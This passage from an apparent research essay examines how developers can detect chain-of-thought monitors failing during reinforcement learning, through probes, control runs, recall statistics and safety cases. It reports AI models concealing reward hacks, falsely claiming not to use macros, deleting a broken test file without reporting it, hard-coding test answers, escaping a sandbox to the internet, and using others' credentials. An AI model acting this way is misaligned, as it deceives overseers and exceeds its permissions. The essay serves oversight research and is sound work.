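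None of this shows trained concealment, because the experiment put no pressure on the models' reasoning. An unmentioned influence can be visible in the activations even when the omission is just baseline unfaithfulness. So a probe that detects a hack the text doesn't mention gives evidence about what the model represents, but not about why the text leaves the hack out.

Evidence on reward hacking itself is more limited. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and made control versions trained on ordinary instructions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two versions' activations, then tested them on the hack-trained versions and on versions trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the classifiers'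 F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. But the classifiers learned to identify which version had produced a response, so they may detect the effects of the fine-tuning more than any particular hack. The researchers also did not train the models to conceal their hacks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a suggestive example from the model's training. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable stating that it hadn't. A tool that translates activations into words described the variable as a trick to mislead a checker, although nothing the model wrote mentioned grading.

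In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't report it. The tool's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the model's text never did. The prompt had said that most of the reward came from passing tests, so the model would be expected to represent grading somewhere.

Anthropic says such cases were rare, and it did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did. It studied early versions of the model and warns that the tool can invent details. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes how a tool of this kind learns. One model turns activations into a description, and another turns the description back into activations. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A different method, which looks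 for individual features in the activations, found signs of rule-breaking during the deletion but no feature for awareness of a grader.

### How training affects the probes

Like CoT monitors, probes can become unreliable if training changes what they read. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that penalties based on a probe shifted the internal states it was reading. They also found that testing only the final checkpoint would have hidden the order of the changes. The classifiers in Jiang and colleagues' *HACKTRACE* stayed accurate under similar penalties, but a developer can't assume that other probes will.

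Keeping probes out of the reward avoids the most direct pressure on the model to evade them. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed problems in training that the features had revealed. Fixing a faulty task is sensible, but could leave the faults that the features don't detect.

A probe may also fail for reasons unrelated to penalties. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to answer first and rationalise afterwards. These probes did not work on cases that people had labelled as unfaithful, whereas probes trained on unmentioned hints worked in some settings. A probe trained on instructed concealment could therefore miss omissions that a model learned in training.

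To compare checkpoints fairly, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses the same pairs of tasks and solutions at every checkpoint and reads the activations before the model starts to answer. Otherwise a probe may only detect whichever hack the model happens to write at that checkpoint. Training a fresh probe on each checkpoint also seems sensible. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information is still there but in a different form.

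Probes are most useful for this question when a developer also has a control model trained without the penalty. Suppose the probes detect 90% of hacks in both models, while a CoT monitor catches 65% of the control's hacks and 20% of the penalised model's. The penalised model then still represents its hacks about as clearly as the control does but reveals them less often in its CoT, as we would expect if the penalty caused concealment. If the probes also fail on the penalised model, either it no longer represents hacks in the way the probes detect or the penalty has affected its activations too.

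Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight. They note that developers have started to use simple probes in some products. Their assessment seems about right for diagnosis too, since a probe can strengthen a comparison between two models but can't replace it.

### Released models without a twin

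People outside the company usually can't compare a released model with a version trained without the pressure, but they can still measure the total miss rate if they have labelled hacks. In the example, the monitor misses 80% of hacks, which is enough to conclude that nobody should rely on it alone. The miss rate doesn't show whether the penalty caused all, some or none of the misses.

An earlier checkpoint would separate the 25 points present at the start from the 55 that appeared later. A previous model is a much weaker substitute because it usually differs in size, data and ability too. For this reason, OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra don't show that training caused it to conceal anything, though they are good evidence that monitors get less information from its reasoning than from earlier models' reasoning.

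Records showing that no grader had access to the reasoning can rule out direct pressure from graders as a cause, but not indirect pressure. If a grader did have access, damage was possible, but access alone doesn't prove that it happened.

When the pressure affected only some kinds of task, as the grading error in Mythos Preview's training did, the unaffected tasks can serve as a partial control. Suppose the miss rate rose by 20 points on the affected tasks compared with the previous model, but by only 12 points on the others. The extra 8 points would be some evidence that the grading did damage. The true effect could be larger, because habits learned on the affected tasks can spread to the others, or smaller, if the affected tasks would have become harder to monitor anyway.

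Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. If companies published a monitor's recall on the same labelled hacks at several points in training, outsiders could see when it began to miss more of them. They would still need a control to tell how much of the change came from the pressure.

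## Checks that could catch a failing monitor earlier

A company that wants to publish its monitor's recall at several points in training has to collect labelled hacks during the run. In most cases so far, evidence that a monitor was failing came after the run, and how long after depended on the method.

| How the failure came to light | Example | When the evidence was available |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The models that concealed hacks on MBPP | At any training step |
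| Matched control runs | Yan and Hewitt's wrong rewards, Google's run with exposed reasoning | Once the control had trained for equally long |
| Standard monitorability tests | GPT-6 Astra | Published at release |
| Scans of past runs | GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Claude models | After release |
| Outside review | Redwood Research on OpenAI's accidental grading | After OpenAI had drafted its conclusions |

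Some of these methods could be used much sooner. For example, a scan for exposed graders can run before the first rollout. Looking for trends during training may also reveal warning signs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, notes that the models probed their surroundings and communicated with each other increasingly often over the training runs, without hiding it much. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

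### Before training

The easiest check is to list every grader and trace what it receives. A developer can hide the reasoning from all graders by default, as Anthropic now does, and then test the block, for example by inserting a unique random string into the reasoning of some test rollouts and searching each grader's input for it. This finds graders that can see the reasoning even if it rarely affects their scores. The developer can then measure how much the reasoning affects those scores by changing the CoT and scoring the rollout again, as Redwood Research suggested.

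Testing every training environment is better than testing a sample. If 10 of 2,000 environments expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

The developer needs a separate list of graders that judge how an answer looks. The developer can't hide the answer from these graders, and their penalties can still spread to the reasoning. A later control run might have to leave these penalties out.

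The developer also needs to measure the monitor's recall on the starting model, but Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success during training. They compared real monitors with simulated ones that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. The simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher initial accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's mistakes if they follow a pattern, which random mistakes don't. The model in these experiments wrote no CoT, so the result is about monitors in general.

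### During training

At each checkpoint, the model can attempt a set of tasks that never affect its reward. Each task needs a loophole and a label that comes from evidence the monitor doesn't read. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues get their labels from hidden tests and a judge, neither of which feeds into the monitor.

Each check needs new rollouts from the current model. Running the monitor on saved transcripts shows whether it still works on old reasoning, but not whether the current model's reasoning is still informative.

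Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at these tasks at each of four checkpoints:

| Training step | Hacks found by hidden tests | Hacks the monitor flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 210 | 160 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 110 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 290 | 60 | 0.21 |

Hacking fell at first and then returned almost to its original level, but someone who saw only the flags would think the model was steadily improving. The drop in recall at step 500 is about one standard error and could easily be chance. By step 1,000, the drop is more than seven standard errors, and the number of hacks has stopped falling. The developer should treat that combination as an alarm and pause the run at step 1,000 to investigate, 500 steps before the worst result.

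OpenAI already tracks the number of flags during reinforcement learning and uses it in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that monitors may miss misbehaviour. It also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Without those evaluations, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in flags meant that the model was misbehaving less or that the monitor was missing more.

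Checking a few rollouts at each of several training steps can help date the start of a problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a CoT monitor checked three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the earliest suspicious step that evidence from later steps supported. Requiring later evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. Three examples are also too few to measure recall, because if 10% of rollouts contain a hack, a sample of three includes at least one only 27% of the time.

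### A monitor that never influences training

According to NDTV Profit, when a rollout triggers one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the rollout in training. This avoids giving the model a direct incentive to hide misconduct in its reasoning. However, a flagged hack still receives its full reward, so training keeps reinforcing it until someone fixes the task.

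The monitor can still influence training indirectly if staff use its flags to decide which tasks to repair.

A developer can check for a failing monitor by keeping a reserve monitor whose verdicts nobody uses to change the training. If the main monitor's recall drops from 80% to 50% while the reserve monitor's stays at 75%, the reasoning still contains evidence that the main monitor no longer picks up. If both drop, the reasoning probably contains less evidence. The reserve monitor should make different mistakes from the main one, so it should at least use a different underlying model. Staff should also look at its results only at fixed points, because if they checked daily, they would gradually start using the results to change the training.

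### How many labelled hacks are enough

A monitor that misses none of n labelled hacks may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how they use it to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

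| Labelled hacks, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Highest plausible miss rate (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.015% |

A single miss among 300 hacks would raise the 95% bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

These bounds assume the hacks are independent. If 300 hacks come from ten attempts at each of 30 problems, the monitor may catch all ten attempts at one problem for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same problem, the 300 hacks provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. The bound is also an average over all kinds of hack. If the 300 include only 30 that tamper with files, the miss rate for that kind could be nearly 10%.

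*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. Similarly, if the hidden tests don't detect a hack, missing it doesn't lower the monitor's score. More generally, a monitor's measured reliability depends on how demanding the test cases are.

Most monitors in the experiments missed far more than 1% of hacks, so developers will often need to check whether recall has fallen. A developer needs about 290 labelled hacks from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. If the model hacks in 5% of attempts, that takes about 5,800 attempts per checkpoint, or 116,000 over 20 checkpoints. DeepSeek used about 5.3 million rollouts to train R1-Zero, so checking 20 checkpoints in a run of that size would add only about 2% more rollouts. Collecting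 30,000 hacks would take 600,000 attempts, about 11% of the run, which is too many to repeat at every checkpoint.

Testing so often also produces false alarms. If recall never changes, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Before stopping an expensive run, a developer can check whether an apparent drop in recall is real by testing the monitor on a fresh set of attempts.

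Reliable labels are harder to get than rollouts. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that a transcript alone doesn't determine whether misalignment is intentional. One model might give a wrong answer by mistake, while another gives the same answer to appear less capable. Tampering with a scoring function is a much clearer case of intentional misalignment. Developers will therefore tend to test monitors on clear cases, which are probably easier to catch, so the measured recall may overstate how well the monitors catch subtler ones.

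### Statements too rare for an average score

Even a precise measurement of average recall can fail to show that the most important sentences have been lost. In Redwood Research's example, losing the rare mentions of a misaligned goal would hardly change recall.

Training that removes a model's statements about its goals could improve the monitor's score. Suppose the tests include 8,000 rollouts labeled innocent, and the monitor flags 400 of them. It flags eight of the 400 because the model mentions a goal of seizing power while doing an ordinary task properly, and these count as false positives. If training removes the statements, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 4.9% and g-mean² rises slightly, but the developer loses some of the best evidence about the model's aims.

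The remedy is to search for such statements and count them separately. If they occur in 1 in 1,000 rollouts, 3,000 rollouts contain three on average, and a complete search that finds none is good evidence that they have become rarer. If they occur in 1 in 100,000, the search has to cover 300,000 rollouts for the same evidence. A search tool with a 0.1% false-positive rate would then return about 300 false alarms alongside the three real statements. A stronger model or a staff member could read that many results, and the rollouts already exist from training.

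Finding no mentions of a goal at the end of training means little unless an earlier checkpoint had some. Even then, training may have removed the goal itself or only the mentions of it, and a developer needs evidence from the model's behaviour to tell which. OpenAI looks for this evidence with auditor agents, which change tasks and environments, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. *How we measure alignment* reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These audits can look for rare failures without waiting for one to occur by chance, but they can also miss them.

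### After training

When recall has fallen, the most informative test is to repeat the affected stage without the suspected pressure. If a faulty grader was introduced at step 4,000 of a 5,000-step run, the developer can retrain the last 1,000 steps from that checkpoint without the grader. This takes about 20% of the original run's compute, or 60% for three repeats to allow for variation between runs. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would delay a release, because it is easy to explain away an inconvenient result afterwards.

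Companies will probably make this comparison rarely for their largest models. A company could avoid an expensive repetition by making the comparison on a small scale before it adds a new grader to a frontier run.

Outsiders need access to the same evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to carry out assessments inside the company. Two of the assessments are directly relevant to CoT monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It will have access to rollouts, checkpoints and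 monitoring records, which could allow it to measure how the monitors' recall changed during the run.

The terms limit what the public will learn, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. OpenAI can't do this simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. thezvi objects that Apollo's access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That objection seems right for accidental grading, which broke a company's own rule where nobody expected it. An assessor whose scope is fixed in advance could easily miss such a failure.

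An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research shows the value of outside access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found flaws in the system. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws, although the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A developer could combine these checks in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

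On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for writing safety cases before reinforcement learning. They cover training, but not the later use of the model inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several recommendations that apply to CoT monitoring:

- Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.
- Live monitoring should have high recall and be able to pause a run automatically.
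- Developers should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards.
- Developers should track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. It also recommends that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Such tracing would help with reasoning habits that a new model inherits from older ones.

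OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list is much better than existing practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a misaligned attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Recommending that monitors have high recall leaves much of the work undone, because someone still has to choose the labelled hacks used to measure it.

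By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload in which models act as agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system that enforces this requirement. Each job needs an identifier before a model can generate output for it, and output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop the job. This speed is useful only if a monitor has detected the problem.

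### Live monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's layers of probes, reviewer models and investigating agents are the part of this scheme that runs continuously. For sensitive workloads, including reinforcement learning, a final layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. These records help because training a model to write different reasoning doesn't change the network logs.

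However, this comparison happens only after the reviewer has flagged something. If the reasoning looks innocent and the reviewer clears the rollout, the investigators won't examine it. A developer can check for missed misbehaviour by sending the investigators a random sample of cleared rollouts. If they check 3,000 and find no misbehaviour, the rule of three puts the rate among all cleared rollouts below 0.1%, assuming the investigators would have recognised any misbehaviour in the sample. A million cleared rollouts could still include up to 1,000 cases.

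The replay of the Hugging Face incident tested the current monitors on recorded behaviour, so it can't show how well they would read a newer model's reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company ran the replay itself and nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began, so the original problem was more basic than low recall. In August, OpenAI said that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other workloads in which models used tools.

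A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an escape from a sandbox leaves traces in the model's actions, while hard-coding the answers to three tests may leave traces only in the code. Neither case is therefore much evidence of how the system handles hacks that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

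Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors. When a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Frequent false positives would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work, which gives the company a reason to make its monitors less sensitive.

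### Practice at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The public record is more scattered for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's closest equivalents are blocking graders from seeing the reasoning by default, the tripwires it is adding, and a training monitor that it does not use in the reward. In September 2026, it also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Google DeepMind's comparison of two training runs for the Gemini 4 Argon card is the best published example of repeating a run without the suspected pressure, although it was not a production run.

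*AI safety at the frontier* reports that both companies also use layered monitoring, in which a probe screens activity first and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Those systems look for misuse by customers, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They don't address misaligned models, or probes that become unreliable during reinforcement learning. Their use is evidence that layered monitoring is practical, but not that it would catch concealment a model learned in training.

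Some AI developers' policies had already moved towards safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's policy required its governance bodies to approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. An older version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of the three developers it examined provided for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model can pass these evaluations while its reasoning becomes less informative, and developers could miss the change unless someone also measures monitorability.

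### When developers select models by the checks

A check can lose its value even if it is never part of the reward, because developers may use it to choose which models to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting models this way is much less harmful than training on the check. In its example, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model would let it pass.

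If the developer trains each model to pass the test, misaligned models learn to pass it, and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains models without the test and discards those that fail, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer has to train between five and six models to find one that passes, which would be extremely expensive for frontier models.

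The advantage depends on the developer drawing new models without learning from the failures. In practice, a team whose model fails the test will adjust the recipe and try again. If these adjustments raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50%, 45 misaligned models pass along with the nine aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 17%. The post says that some overfitting is possible, but that there should be much less of it than with direct training. It also says that selection helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. One commenter adds that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one doesn't help much.

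*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a strict division between measures for training and measures for validation. It argues that some measures work better in training and others work better held out, and that the measures a developer holds out determine how well it can still measure alignment. For CoT monitoring, the hidden tests are a reasonable candidate for training, while the monitor's verdict on the reasoning should be held out. A developer that uses hidden tests in the reward needs different ones to supply the labels.

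The best score among several versions of a model also tends to overstate that version's true recall. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 70%, and the developer measures each on 300 labelled hacks. The best of the ten will score about 74% on average, by chance. A developer should therefore measure the chosen version again on hacks that played no part in the choice. It also needs to replace those hacks regularly, because each decision based on them makes them less independent. This requires more labels, which are already scarce.

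Companies may soon be more tempted to select for good monitorability scores. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability limits, and wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on monitorability. If a company needs a good monitorability score before it can build a stronger model, it will have a large commercial reason to raise that score by whatever means it can. This would be harder if an outside body held the labelled tasks and replaced them after each use, though the company would learn something about the tasks every time one of its models was tested on them.
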